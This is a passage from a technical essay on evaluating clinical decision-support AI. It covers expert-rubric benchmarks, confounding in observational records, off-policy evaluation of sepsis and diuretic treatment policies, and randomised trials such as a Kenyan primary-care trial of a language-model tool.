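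The NOHARM researchers tried to limit the influence of local practice. Specialists from different institutions reviewed the cases, and in 61% of them they added missing details or adjusted the original advice, partly so that it would apply outside a single institution. But the raters worked mainly in academic medical centres, which the researchers list as a limitation. The choice of actions could also introduce bias. A good treatment that none of the eight models proposed is missing from the rubric, so an answer that recommends it gets no credit.

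The paper reports that the three physicians' ratings fell within a three-point range for 95.5% of actions classed as appropriate or inappropriate. That range allows some real disagreement, because ratings of 6, 7 and 8 count as agreement even though 6 means "uncertain". On whether an answer contained a given action, the automated grader agreed with physicians (a kappa of 0.804) about as often as physicians agreed with each other (0.784). This comparison does not measure whether the action would help the patient.

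OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, applies a similar approach to 5,000 health conversations. Its rubrics came from 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries, a much wider group than NOHARM's 29 raters. OpenAI checked its automated grader against physicians' judgments of whether an answer met a criterion. This check does not test whether the criterion is right, because two doctors can agree that an answer recommends treatment B but disagree about whether it should.

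Neither benchmark links its items to patient outcomes. The NOHARM researchers state that their harm rates do not estimate how often patients would be harmed. On their rubric, individual models made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, compared with 37% for a plan to do nothing. The ranking is informative if the specialists' ratings are right, but better-rated plans do not always lead to better outcomes. In a Kenyan trial, software improved the quality of treatment plans without significantly reducing treatment failures. As with guideline rules, recording the grade of evidence behind each item would make such rubrics more useful.

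### Whether panels reward thoroughness

A long list of tests can look more careful than a short one. Bergamaschi and colleagues cite research in which language models favoured more tests and referrals than the treating physicians, substantially raising the projected cost of care. In another study they cite, physicians' plans were more practical and cost-effective than those of a conversational AI. *Sense and Sensitivity* found that most models escalated care unnecessarily more often than physicians did. Qwen2.5-32B was a partial exception. It was less likely than several other models to send patients for care they didn't need, but it gave substantially more harmful advice in some versions of the cases. A model can therefore err in either direction, and an evaluation that counts only omissions would miss unnecessary care.

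NOHARM's scoring shows how a rubric can favour the longer plan. It combines precision, the weighted share of a plan's listed actions that experts rated appropriate, with recall, the weighted share of the appropriate actions that the plan included. Mild, moderate and severe items have weights of 1, 8 and 24, and uncertain items count for a third as much. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two:

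$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose a case has one appropriate action with a weight of 24, two with a weight of 8 and four with a weight of 1, for a total of 44. A short plan includes the most important action and one of the next two. Its precision is 100%, its recall is 32/44, or 73%, and its score is 84%. A long plan includes all seven actions and adds six tests of uncertain value, each with a weight of one third. Its precision falls only to 44/46, or 96%, and its score is 98%. The six tests lower the score by about two points, and tests missing from the rubric would not lower it at all.

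The physicians who rated the actions were instructed to consider only medical harm to the patient and to ignore cost, as the RAND/UCLA method requires. The NOHARM researchers note that many wasteful actions fall into the uncertain category, which carries the smallest penalty. When they also penalised very long answers, the ranking of the models hardly changed. This result counts against the idea that some models rank higher only because they write more. It does not show that the extra tests were worth doing, because a short answer can recommend many tests.

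Their randomised study of 101 American generalist physicians raises the same question. Physicians scored higher with help from GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, than without AI, but they left out many of its suggestions that the rubric counted as appropriate. They would have scored even higher if they had included every suggestion. The researchers see this as wasted potential, and some of it surely was, since a busy doctor can miss a good idea. But many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which the researchers accept that some doctors may not have thought they were expected to write down. Bergamaschi and colleagues make a similar point about their own primary care physicians, who usually write short notes, spread tests over several visits and avoid tests that are unlikely to change the treatment.

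Reviewers have good reason to penalise omissions heavily. More than 80% of the potentially severe errors in NOHARM were omissions, and a patient can die because nobody ordered the right test. The K Health adjudicators often marked physicians down for leaving out tests or referrals, including urine cultures for patients with repeated infections. But they also marked the AI down for sending some patients to the emergency department unnecessarily, including young, healthy people with COVID-19, so they were not simply rewarding the longer plan.

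Extra tests can harm patients as well as waste money. If each test wrongly flags 5% of healthy people, and the errors are independent, a healthy patient who has ten unnecessary tests has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. That can lead to scans, biopsies and drugs the patient doesn't need. A panel that rates each test separately may miss this combined risk, because each test looks almost harmless by itself.

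An evaluator can test whether a panel favours longer plans by adding unnecessary tests to some of them. For example, the evaluator could take 50 sound plans, make a copy of each with three safe but pointless tests added, and randomly give each panellist one version of each plan. If the padded plans score at least as high as the originals, the panel does not penalise waste, and its preference for a language model's plans may partly be a preference for longer lists. The evaluator can also ask panellists which items they would delete, so that they consider directly whether each item is needed. Reporting the number of tests and the cost of each plan beside its rating lets readers see whether higher-rated plans involve more tests or cost more.

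## Estimating patient outcomes from past records

A panel's approval, like agreement with clinicians or a guideline, does not show whether patients recover. A few of the Watson studies used outcomes from hospital records to compare survival between patients whose treatment matched the software's advice and patients whose treatment did not, but this kind of comparison can make a useless model look excellent.

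Suppose a drug has no effect. Half of 1,000 patients are frail, and 40% of the frail patients die, compared with 10% of the others. Doctors give the drug to 80% of the frail patients and 20% of the others.

| | Treated | Deaths among treated | Untreated | Deaths among untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frail | 400 | 160 (40%) | 100 | 40 (40%) |
| Not frail | 100 | 10 (10%) | 400 | 40 (10%) |
| All | 500 | 170 (34%) | 500 | 80 (16%) |

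A model that advised against the drug for everyone would match the treatment of the 500 untreated patients, whose mortality was less than half that of the treated patients. But following its advice would save nobody, because 250 of the 1,000 patients die with or without the drug. The difference in mortality is due to confounding by indication, since doctors gave the drug mostly to people who were already more likely to die. If doctors had instead withheld the drug from most frail patients, as they often do with chemotherapy, the same useless drug would seem to protect people.

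Similar comparisons still appear in published work. Guo, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Learning dynamic treatment strategies for coronary heart diseases by artificial intelligence*, trained a drug recommender on 13,762 intensive care patients. Its choices resembled the clinicians' much more closely for patients who survived than for those who died. That could mean its advice was good, or that dying patients have complicated illnesses and get unusual combinations of drugs, which would be hard for any model to match.

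### Weighting the patients

In the example, comparing frail patients only with other frail patients solves the problem, since 40% die in both groups. Off-policy evaluation extends this idea to a whole policy. It estimates from past records how patients would have fared under a policy that nobody used.

Let $Y$ be 1 if a patient dies and 0 otherwise. Expected mortality under a new policy $\pi$ is

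$$V(\pi) = \sum_x P(x) \sum_t \pi(t \mid x)\, E[Y \mid do(t), x]$$

If the characteristics $x$ include every confounder, patients with the same $x$ are comparable whichever treatment they got, so $E[Y \mid do(t), x]$ equals the recorded average $E[Y \mid t, x]$. Multiplying and dividing by the behaviour policy $\pi_0$ then gives

$$V(\pi) = \sum_x P(x) \sum_t \pi_0(t \mid x)\, \frac{\pi(t \mid x)}{\pi_0(t \mid x)}\, E[Y \mid t, x] = E_{\pi_0}\left[\frac{\pi(T \mid X)}{\pi_0(T \mid X)}\, Y\right]$$

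The last expression is an average over patients whom clinicians treated in their usual way, so an evaluator can calculate it from records. Each patient's weight is the probability that the new policy would choose the treatment they received, divided by the probability that clinicians would choose it.

Under a "never treat" policy, every treated patient in the example has a weight of 0. An untreated frail patient has a weight of 1/0.2, or 5, because doctors left one in five frail patients untreated. An untreated patient who is not frail has a weight of 1/0.8, or 1.25. There were 40 deaths in each untreated group, so the weighted deaths are 40 × 5 + 40 × 1.25 = 250 in 1,000, or 25%. The same calculation for "always treat" also gives 25%, so the two estimates correctly show that the drug has no effect.

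The estimate is right only if the records contain every confounder. If the hospital had not recorded frailty, the evaluator would see that doctors treated half of all patients, give each untreated patient a weight of 2 and get 16% again. Nothing in the data would reveal the mistake. In Weisenthal's statin example, the missing confounder is socioeconomic status, which hospital records may well leave out.

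The method also requires that doctors sometimes gave each treatment to the kinds of patient for whom the new policy recommends it. If doctors had treated every frail patient, the records would contain no untreated frail patients from whom to estimate mortality under "never treat". Weighted importance sampling, a common version of the method that divides by the total of the weights instead of the number of patients, would then estimate mortality at 10%, which is the rate among patients who are not frail.

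The evaluator also needs good estimates of $\pi_0$. In a trial that assigns treatment by coin toss, it is 0.5 for everyone. In hospital records, the evaluator must estimate it from what doctors did, and the survey *Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2019) says the outcome estimate depends critically on getting these probabilities right. If doctors leave 2% of some group untreated and the evaluator's model estimates 4%, the untreated patients will count half as much as they should.

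A doubly robust estimator adds a second model, $\hat m(x,t)$, which predicts each patient's risk of death under each treatment:

$$\hat V_{DR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\sum_t \pi(t \mid x_i)\,\hat m(x_i,t) + \frac{\pi(t_i \mid x_i)}{\hat\pi_0(t_i \mid x_i)}\,\bigl(y_i - \hat m(x_i,t_i)\bigr)\right]$$

The first part is the model's prediction for the new policy, and the second corrects it using the model's errors on real patients. Suppose the model wrongly predicts that 30% of frail patients die, but is right about the others. For "never treat", it predicts 20% mortality overall. But 40 of the 100 untreated frail patients died, not the predicted 30. Each of those ten extra deaths has a weight of 5, so together they add 50 deaths per 1,000 patients and raise the estimate to the correct 25%.

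With enough patients, this estimator gives the right answer if either the outcome model or the estimated behaviour policy is correct. When frailty is missing from the records, both are wrong, so this guarantee does not hold.

### How the data run out

Many treatments involve a series of decisions. The weight for a series is the product of the weights for its steps:

$$w = \prod_{t} \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_0(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

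Here $s_t$ is the patient's condition at step $t$ and $a_t$ is the treatment given. If the new policy always recommends one particular action, a patient whose doctors chose differently even once has a weight of 0. Suppose clinicians make the recommended choice 20% of the time. After three decisions, about 8 in 1,000 patients still match (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008). One more death among those eight would raise estimated mortality by 12.5 percentage points. Even if clinicians make the recommended choice 80% of the time, only about 55 patients in 1,000 match after 13 decisions.

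The usual warning sign is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted patients that would give an estimate about as precise as the weighted one:

$$ESS = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

A hundred patients with equal weights have an effective sample size of 100. If one of them has a weight of 100 and the rest have a weight of 1, the effective sample size falls to about 4, because that one patient carries about half the total weight. In the frailty example, 500 patients match "never treat", but their unequal weights reduce the effective sample size to 320.

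Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, measured the problem in real data. They used reinforcement learning, which looks for the series of decisions that earns the highest total reward, to learn a sepsis policy from 19,275 intensive care patients. Every four hours the policy chose doses of intravenous fluid and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Of 3,855 test patients, an average of only 25 had received exactly the recommended treatment throughout. (Gottesman and colleagues call this count the effective sample size. The formula above would give 25 at most.)

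Those 25 patients also had unusually short records, covering an average of 3.7 four-hour intervals compared with 13 for all patients, so the test provided little information about long stays in intensive care. A policy that always made the clinicians' most common choice matched more patients, but still only 167. Gottesman and colleagues therefore recommend evaluating policies that are close to what doctors do, or that give some probability to several treatments, so that more patients count toward the estimate.

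### The AI Clinician

In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) used these methods to argue that software could choose better sepsis treatments than doctors did. They trained the software on 17,083 intensive care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital. For each four-hour period, they grouped patients into 750 states using 48 items of information such as vital signs and test results. They divided doses into five levels of fluid and five of vasopressor, which made 25 possible actions. The software earned 100 points if a patient survived for 90 days and lost 100 if the patient died.

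The software counted how often patients moved from one state to another after each action, ignoring moves seen fewer than five times. It then calculated which action in each state would earn the most points in the long run. The researchers built 500 versions, chose the one with the highest lower confidence bound and tested it on 79,073 admissions at 128 other American hospitals.

Using weighted importance sampling, the researchers estimated a value of 56.9 for the clinicians' treatment and 84.5 for the AI policy. The AI would have given less fluid and more vasopressor, keeping patients on vasopressors 30% of the time instead of 17%. The researchers also reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the AI's recommendations.

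If we ignore a small discount for later rewards, the two values correspond to mortality of about 22% and 8%. Such a large improvement from changing the doses of two familiar treatments should arouse suspicion, particularly since Komorowski and colleagues note that all attempts in the previous 10 to 15 years to develop new treatments that reduce sepsis deaths had failed.

Earlier in 2018, Gottesman and colleagues, who included three of the AI Clinician's developers, had shown how such results could arise. Using sepsis patients from the same Boston database, they plotted mortality against the difference between the dose a policy recommended and the dose patients received. The graph was U-shaped, with mortality lowest where the two doses matched. But they got the same shape for a policy that chose treatments at random and for one that never treated anybody.

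For "never treat", deaths rise with distance from zero because sicker patients get higher doses and die more often. The other policies gave similar graphs because of how the researchers had divided the doses. Most non-zero dose levels were so small compared with the highest doses that recommending one looked almost the same as recommending nothing.

Their weighted estimates had a similar fault. One ranked "never treat" above every other policy, including the doctors', because the only patients whose care matched that policy had needed neither treatment. According to *Trajectory Inspection* (2020), other sepsis researchers had also found that a "zero-drug" policy scored well on the methods they used to justify their learned policies.

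The recommendations were unstable. When Gottesman and colleagues reran a simpler version of the software with a different random start for grouping patients, it chose the same treatment only 26% of the time. Some learned policies recommended minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors had almost never tried this, so the records held few bad outcomes to count against it.

Jeter and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, examined the same problem in the AI Clinician itself and found that giving no drugs usually scored higher than the clinicians' policy. They also showed the doses their version of the software suggested for a patient whose blood pressure stayed low for hours. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*,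 replied with two fair objections. The attempted reproduction used a different model and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both treatments, and one patient's record proves little.

Their answer on the zero-drug policy is less convincing. They agreed that the method gives this policy a high value by counting only the healthiest patients, but argued that the AI policy could not have benefited in this way because it recommends more vasopressor than doctors gave. This shows that the AI Clinician does not simply recommend withholding treatment, but not that the patients who matched its advice were typical. Its estimated value could also be too high if its advice matched doctors' decisions mainly for patients who recovered quickly.

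To keep every patient in the calculation, the developers had the AI policy choose its preferred action 99% of the time during the evaluation and one of the other 24 actions the remaining 1%. This prevents weights of zero, but the weights can still be very unequal. If doctors chose two actions equally often and the AI preferred one of them, then after a single step a patient who got the preferred action would have about 2,400 times the weight of a patient who got the other. In 237 of the 750 states, doctors had chosen the recommended action no more than 5% of the time.

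Komorowski and colleagues acknowledged that off-policy evaluation is very difficult and described the AI Clinician as "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device. In January 2019, they had joined Gottesman and others in publishing guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare. Gottesman and colleagues had earlier recommended checking with clinicians that the data include what guides their decisions, avoiding actions that doctors rarely took, reporting effective sample sizes and examining where the policy departs from practice.

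### Diuretics in Michigan

Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, followed much of that advice. Loop diuretics make the body shed fluid, which helps patients with fluid building up in their lungs. The researchers studied 36,570 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine from 2015 to 2019 in which the patient needed extra oxygen within a day of arrival. Their software decided once a day, for up to eight days, whether to give a loop diuretic. They trained it on data from the years up to 2018 and tested it on 6,805 stays in 2019.

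The software sorted patients into 60 states. In 36 of them, the choice of treatment seemed to make little difference, so the policy deferred to the clinicians. In another 22, it recommended what most clinicians already did. It went against the majority in only two states, where it always recommended a diuretic but clinicians gave one about a third of the time.

| | All test patients | Patients who passed through the two states |
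|---|---|---|
| Hospital stays | 6,805 | 2,152 |
| Estimated mortality, clinicians | 6.2% | 3.8% |
| Estimated mortality, new policy | 5.7% | 2.2% |
| Reduction in percentage points | 0.52 | 1.58 |
| 95% interval for the reduction | −0.03 to 1.05 | 0.38 to 2.75 |
| Effective sample size | 3,168 | 550 |

These effective sample sizes are far better than those in the sepsis work because there were only two possible actions and fewer decisions, and the policy deferred in many states. When the researchers removed the deferral, every policy's effective sample size was below 10% of the number of patients used to select it.

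The interval for all test patients just includes zero, so the overall gain could be due to chance. The estimates imply about 35 fewer deaths among all test patients and 34 fewer among those who passed through the two states, so this group accounts for nearly all of the apparent benefit. These patients were somewhat older than average and had signs of mild kidney trouble, which Lee and colleagues suggest may explain why clinicians hesitated to give diuretics. They also had higher levels of a blood marker of fluid overload, which suggests that some would have benefited from them.

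A doctor who examines two patients with the same recorded state may see that one is dehydrated and withhold diuretics from that patient. If the dehydrated patients were also more likely to die, diuretics would seem to save lives even if they had no effect. Lee and colleagues used a wide range of recorded information, but they accept that hidden confounding may remain and call for prospective testing. Their data came from one hospital, and the software did not choose the dose or the time of day.

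### Vasopressin in septic shock

Patients in septic shock have dangerously low blood pressure, which doctors usually treat first with the vasopressor norepinephrine. Guidelines suggest adding a second vasopressor, vasopressin, if norepinephrine is not enough, but give little guidance on when. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS), Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) trained software on 3,608 patients at five Californian hospitals to decide each hour whether to start vasopressin. They then tested the software's rule on another 628 patients from those hospitals and 10,217 from 227 others across the United States.

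In the outside hospitals, clinicians gave vasopressin to 31% of patients, while the rule recommended it for 87%. The rule also recommended starting it at a lower norepinephrine dose, with a median of 0.20 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute, compared with 0.37 for clinicians. Using weighted importance sampling, the study estimated that the rule would score 31 points higher than clinicians on its reward scale (95% interval 15 to 52).

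A second analysis compared hours in which treatment matched the rule with hours in which it did not, using weighting to adjust for recorded differences between patients. Matching the rule was associated with 19% lower odds of death in hospital (odds ratio 0.81, 95% interval 0.73 to 0.91).

The study covered thousands of patients, but few received the recommended treatment throughout. When the rule recommended vasopressin and clinicians gave it, only 14% of patients started it in the recommended hour. Together with the other published counts, this implies that treatment followed the rule from start to finish for only about 8% of the outside patients. The hourly analysis can use partial matches, but it still requires records of why doctors started early or late. The records did not include the source of the infection or how soon doctors brought it under control.

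The result also depended on some technical choices. When the researchers discounted later rewards slightly more, the odds ratio moved to 0.91 and its interval included 1 (no effect). The result was also no longer statistically significant when they used two-hour periods instead of one-hour periods, or weighted every part of the reward equally. In *ABC'S of AI*, Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026) object that the simple rules tested against the software were poor comparisons. One rule started vasopressin only when norepinephrine exceeded 0.7 micrograms, although some doctors already start it at 0.25. A rule that started it at 0.25 might have done as well as the software.

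Tr

ial results are less encouraging. Murray and colleagues cite pooled trials of vasopressin and related drugs that found a risk ratio for death of 0.95 (95% interval 0.87 to 1.04). With about 41% of patients dying, an odds ratio of 0.81 corresponds to a risk ratio of roughly 0.88, so the trials don't rule out a benefit of that size. They also didn't test the software's timing. *Modulation of the Vasopressin System in Distributive and Cardiogenic Shock* describes a 778-patient trial in which vasopressin did not improve survival overall. Among patients with less severe shock, however, 26.5% died within 28 days on vasopressin, compared with 35.7% on norepinephrine alone. This is consistent with OVISS, but later trials often fail to replicate a benefit found in one subgroup of an otherwise negative trial.

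A trial at 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho provides a more direct test by randomising hospitals to periods of earlier or later vasopressin. Under its *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock*, hospitals start the drug when other vasopressors reach the equivalent of 0.1 micrograms of norepinephrine in the earlier periods and 0.4 in the later ones. The trial does not use the OVISS software, but it tests the software's main suggestion. Until there is such evidence, the critical-care doctor Natalie Achamallah seems right to say, in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, that OVISS does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do.

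### Why local practice survives training on outcomes

Training on outcomes instead of imitation brings the software's objective closer to the patient's utility. The software can then learn to avoid a local habit that harms patients, since the habit should earn a low reward, but only if some doctors at the hospital did something else. If every doctor in a hospital waits until norepinephrine reaches 0.5 micrograms before starting vasopressin, no one can tell from its records whether starting at 0.2 would save lives. Gottesman and colleagues warn researchers not to expect the data to reveal a superb treatment that no clinician tried.

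OVISS shows how this can shape a recommendation. In the Californian hospitals where the software trained, doctors who used vasopressin typically started it at a norepinephrine dose of 0.14 micrograms. In the Pennsylvanian hospitals used for testing, they started at 0.6. Software trained in Pennsylvania would have had far fewer early starts to learn from, and might have learned to recommend starting later. The early starts in the Californian records were a local custom, though that does not make their timing wrong. Nor did the software merely copy the Californian doctors, since it recommended vasopressin much more often than they did.

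A cautious policy that stays close to clinicians' choices also preserves their habits. Lee and colleagues' policy deferred to clinicians or followed their majority in 58 of 60 states, which made it easier to evaluate and less disruptive to use. But if most of the hospital's doctors had a bad habit in one of those states, the policy would probably repeat it. Guo and colleagues' objective, like Weisenthal's blend, balances expected rewards against closeness to the clinicians' prescriptions. They also limited the choice to the hospital's 500 most prescribed drugs. An evaluator who knows only that such a system "learned from outcomes" could miss how much of its advice comes from imitating prescriptions.

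The chosen outcome may be a poor substitute for what patients need. The OVISS reward combined death with changes in blood pressure, blood lactate, organ failure and norepinephrine dose. According to Murray and colleagues, a death subtracted 20 points and each reduction in norepinephrine added 1, so 21 reductions over a long stay could outweigh a death. Trials have confirmed that vasopressin allows doctors to use less norepinephrine, but not that it reduces deaths overall. This reward would therefore favour vasopressin even if the drug saved no lives. However, the weighted estimate also favoured the rule when the researchers scored deaths alone.

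Komorowski and colleagues chose survival as the AI Clinician's reward because, they point out, treatments can improve blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels and still leave patients worse off in the long run. Even deaths in hospital can reflect local custom. A hospital that moves dying patients to a hospice will record fewer deaths than one that keeps them, and software rewarded for survival to discharge would give that hospital's treatments undeserved credit. Deaths within 90 days are a fairer measure, though the hospital may not know about deaths after discharge.

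### Testing the estimate

An evaluator can check the method by applying it to a question that a trial has already answered. For example, they could use records from before 2017 to estimate mortality with and without oxygen among patients with suspected heart attacks and normal blood oxygen. DETO2X found no reduction in deaths, so an estimate that showed a large one would reveal a fault in the method or the data. The stroke registry estimate for thrombolysis passed a similar test, because it came close to the trials' results. Passing is reassuring mainly for treatments that doctors prescribe for similar reasons, since a method that adjusts well for the choice to give oxygen may not do so for the choice to give vasopressin.

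Negative controls are comparisons that should show no effect. In the frailty example, the evaluator could use falls in the year before admission as the outcome, since a drug given in hospital cannot have caused them. If treated patients still had more of these falls after weighting, the weights would not have removed the difference in frailty.

As a negative control, Kalimouttou and colleagues tested whether matching the rule was associated with whether a death fell in an odd or an even time block. They found no clear association (odds ratio 1.17, 95% interval 0.94 to 1.44). This is weak reassurance, because very sick patients are about as likely to die in odd blocks as in even ones, so severity could badly confound the main result without producing an association in this test.

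Their other control, a rule of starting vasopressin two hours after shock began whatever the patient's condition, was more informative. They found no benefit from it (odds ratio 1.10, 95% interval 0.94 to 1.30). Gottesman and colleagues' random and "never treat" policies serve the same purpose. An evaluator should always include some obviously bad policies, and distrust an evaluation method that scores them as highly as the new policy.

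A sensitivity analysis asks how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to explain the result. For a risk ratio $RR$ above 1, the E-value is

$$E = RR + \sqrt{RR\,(RR-1)}$$

When the outcome is common, the square root of the odds ratio is a rough substitute for the risk ratio. If the ratio is below 1, one inverts it before applying the formula. In OVISS, the square root of 0.81 is 0.9 and its inverse is 1.11, which gives the E-value of 1.46 that Kalimouttou and colleagues report. A hidden factor could therefore explain the whole association if it made matching the rule and surviving each 1.46 times as likely. For the weaker end of the interval, 0.91, the formula gives 1.27, so a hidden factor of that strength could make the result compatible with no effect.

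Those numbers are modest compared with the frailty example, where frail patients were four times as likely as the others to get the drug and four times as likely to die. Prompt antibiotics could plausibly have an influence of 1.46, and Murray and colleagues list them among the confounders that OVISS did not capture. Estimates for long series of decisions are even more sensitive to hidden factors. If a hidden factor made the weight at each step wrong by 20%, always in the same direction, the total weight would be wrong by a factor of more than ten after 13 steps.

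Differences between doctors offer a way round some hidden confounders. Suppose patients see whichever of two doctors is on duty, so both doctors treat the same mix of frail and other patients. One prescribes a drug to 70% of them and the other to 30%. The evaluator compares all of one doctor's patients with all of the other's, including those who did not get the drug, so each doctor's reasons for choosing particular patients no longer matter. The estimated effect is

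$$\frac{E[Y \mid Z=1] - E[Y \mid Z=0]}{E[T \mid Z=1] - E[T \mid Z=0]}$$

where $Z$ is 1 for patients of the doctor who prescribes more. If the drug does nothing, 25% of both doctors' patients die and the estimate is zero, even though the treated patients die more often than the untreated. If 24% of the keener doctor's patients die and 26% of the other's, the effect is −2 points divided by 40, a reduction in mortality of five percentage points among patients whose treatment depends on which doctor they see.

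This natural experiment fails if sicker patients seek out one of the doctors, or if the doctor who prescribes more is also better at something else, such as spotting infections early. The evaluator can partly check for the first problem by comparing the two groups' ages and recorded illnesses, but the second is harder to detect. Comparing hospitals raises the same concern, since a hospital that gives more thrombolysis may also have better stroke nurses.

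Such studies also need many patients. Reliably detecting the difference between 24% and 26% takes about 7,300 patients on each side of the comparison, so an evaluator would usually have to group many doctors by how often they prescribe. The estimate then covers a single treatment decision, not a whole policy, and doesn't apply to patients whom every doctor would treat alike.

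## Randomised trials of recommenders

In a randomised trial of a recommender, researchers randomly choose which patients, clinicians or hospitals will have it, so even unrecorded differences between the groups, such as frailty, tend to balance out. A natural experiment instead relies on two doctors happening to see the same mix of patients.

Advice helps only if a clinician reads it, acts on it and gets the treatment to the patient. A trial also covers these steps, which the other methods miss. If patients do no better, though, the result alone does not show whether the advice was poor or clinicians ignored good advice.

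### Whom to randomise and what to measure

Randomising individual patients gives the most information per patient, but a clinician who sees the software's advice for one patient may remember it when treating another who is supposed to get usual care. Randomising clinicians avoids this, although colleagues in the same clinic can still tell each other what the software advised. Randomising whole hospitals prevents most of this leakage, but a trial can include only a limited number of hospitals, and randomisation may not balance the differences between them.

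Patients of the same clinician also tend to have similar results, so they provide less information than the same number of unrelated patients. To make up for this, researchers multiply the number of patients they need by the design effect:

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

Here $m$ is the number of patients per clinician or hospital, and $\rho$ measures how similar results are among patients in the same group. With 90 patients per clinician and a $\rho$ of 0.0056, the trial needs 1.5 times as many patients. With 280 per hospital and the same $\rho$, it needs about 2.6 times as many.

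Researchers must also choose what to measure. Clinicians' actions, such as prescriptions, change soonest and studying them requires the fewest patients, but a change may be for the worse. Experts can judge whether the change is an improvement, but their ratings have all the weaknesses of panels. Only health outcomes, such as deaths or return visits, show whether patients benefited. If patients do no better, measuring all three helps researchers find out why.

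### How agreement shrinks the effect

When a recommender suggests what the clinician was going to do anyway, the patient gets the same treatment with or without it. The average effect across all patients is therefore

$$\text{effect} = q \times f \times \delta$$

where $q$ is the share of patients for whom the advice departs from usual care, $f$ is the share of those for whom clinicians follow it, and $\delta$ is the average change in outcome when they do.

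Suppose 20% of patients fail to recover under usual care, and following the advice where it differs from usual care lowers that to 10%. Suppose also that clinicians follow such advice only half the time. The last column shows how many patients a trial needs in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, ignoring the design effect.

| Advice departs from usual care for | Not recovered, usual care | Not recovered, with recommender | Patients per group |
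|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of patients | 20% | 15% | 900 |
| 50% | 20% | 17.5% | 3,800 |
| 10% | 20% | 19.5% | 100,000 |

In the last row, the advice is as good as in the first, but the trial has to be about 110 times larger. If the researchers analyse patients with departures separately, they again need 900 of them per group, which means enrolling 9,000 per group instead of 100,000.

For a fair comparison, researchers must identify departures in the same way in both groups. In the usual-care group, the software can run silently and log the advice it would have given. In the other group, nobody knows what clinicians would have done without the advice unless they write down a plan before seeing it. Alternatively, researchers can use information from before the consultation to predict the site's usual treatment for each patient, and count a departure whenever the recommender's choice differs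 from that prediction.

Comparing cases where clinicians followed a recommender's advice with cases where they ignored it is not a fair substitute for a randomised trial, because the clinicians choose which advice to follow. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, a review, describes a sepsis alert called TREWS. When clinicians acted on an alert within three hours, hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower than when they left it unaddressed. The review presents this as evidence that the alert improves outcomes. But clinicians may be slower to act when a patient's symptoms are confusing or treatment seems futile, and such patients may be more likely to die anyway.

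A trial may not reveal that a recommender has learned local practice, because patients in both groups may receive the same treatment. Suppose every doctor at a hospital gives treatment B, which cures 60% of patients, although A would cure 70%. A recommender trained there will recommend B. In a trial at the same hospital, 60% of patients would recover in both groups, and the developer could truthfully report that the software was no worse than usual care. Researchers could detect the problem by adding a third group, whose clinicians receive advice based on trial evidence. They could also test the software at a hospital that normally gives A, but that would encourage doctors there to use a worse treatment.

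### AI Consult in Kenya

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the first trials to measure patient outcomes when a language model advises on care. The trial tested a tool called AI Consult at 16 clinics run by Penda Health, a private network in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. The tool improved treatment plans but did not significantly reduce treatment failures.

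As a clinical officer fills in the patient's record, the tool sends the entries to OpenAI's GPT-4o with instructions that include Kenyan treatment guidelines. It then shows a green signal for no concerns, yellow for minor ones or red for critical ones, with suggestions that the officer may accept or ignore.

The researchers randomised 103 clinical officers, 52 to have the tool and 51 to work without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Research assistants who did not know which group each patient was in phoned the patients after three and 14 days. A panel of six Kenyan family physicians then decided which patients had treatment failure. Treatment failure included coming back with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, and dying. It also included missed diagnoses and inappropriate prescriptions, so the main outcome still depended partly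 on expert judgement.

| Outcome | With AI Consult | Without | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 102 of 4,693 (2.2%) | 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) | 0.77 (0.55–1.08) |
| Death or hospital admission | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) | 0.77 (0.30–1.94) |
| Correct antibiotic use, patients with fever | 61 of 145 (42%) | 79 of 170 (46%) | 0.86 (0.48–1.55) |

In a separate review of 2,000 consultations, the physicians were more likely to rate the treatment plan appropriate when the officer had the tool (adjusted odds ratio 1.71, 95% interval 1.25 to 2.34). They also rated the diagnoses and the completeness of the notes higher.

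The group with the tool had eight more treatment failures, a crude odds ratio of 1.08, but after adjustment its odds of failure were 23% lower. The direction probably changed because the two groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585.

Two imaginary clinics show how this can reverse a result:

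| | Failures with the tool | Failures without |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic P, sicker patients | 90 of 3,000 (3%) | 40 of 1,000 (4%) |
| Clinic Q, healthier patients | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 30 of 3,000 (1%) |
| Both | 98 of 4,000 (2.45%) | 70 of 4,000 (1.75%) |

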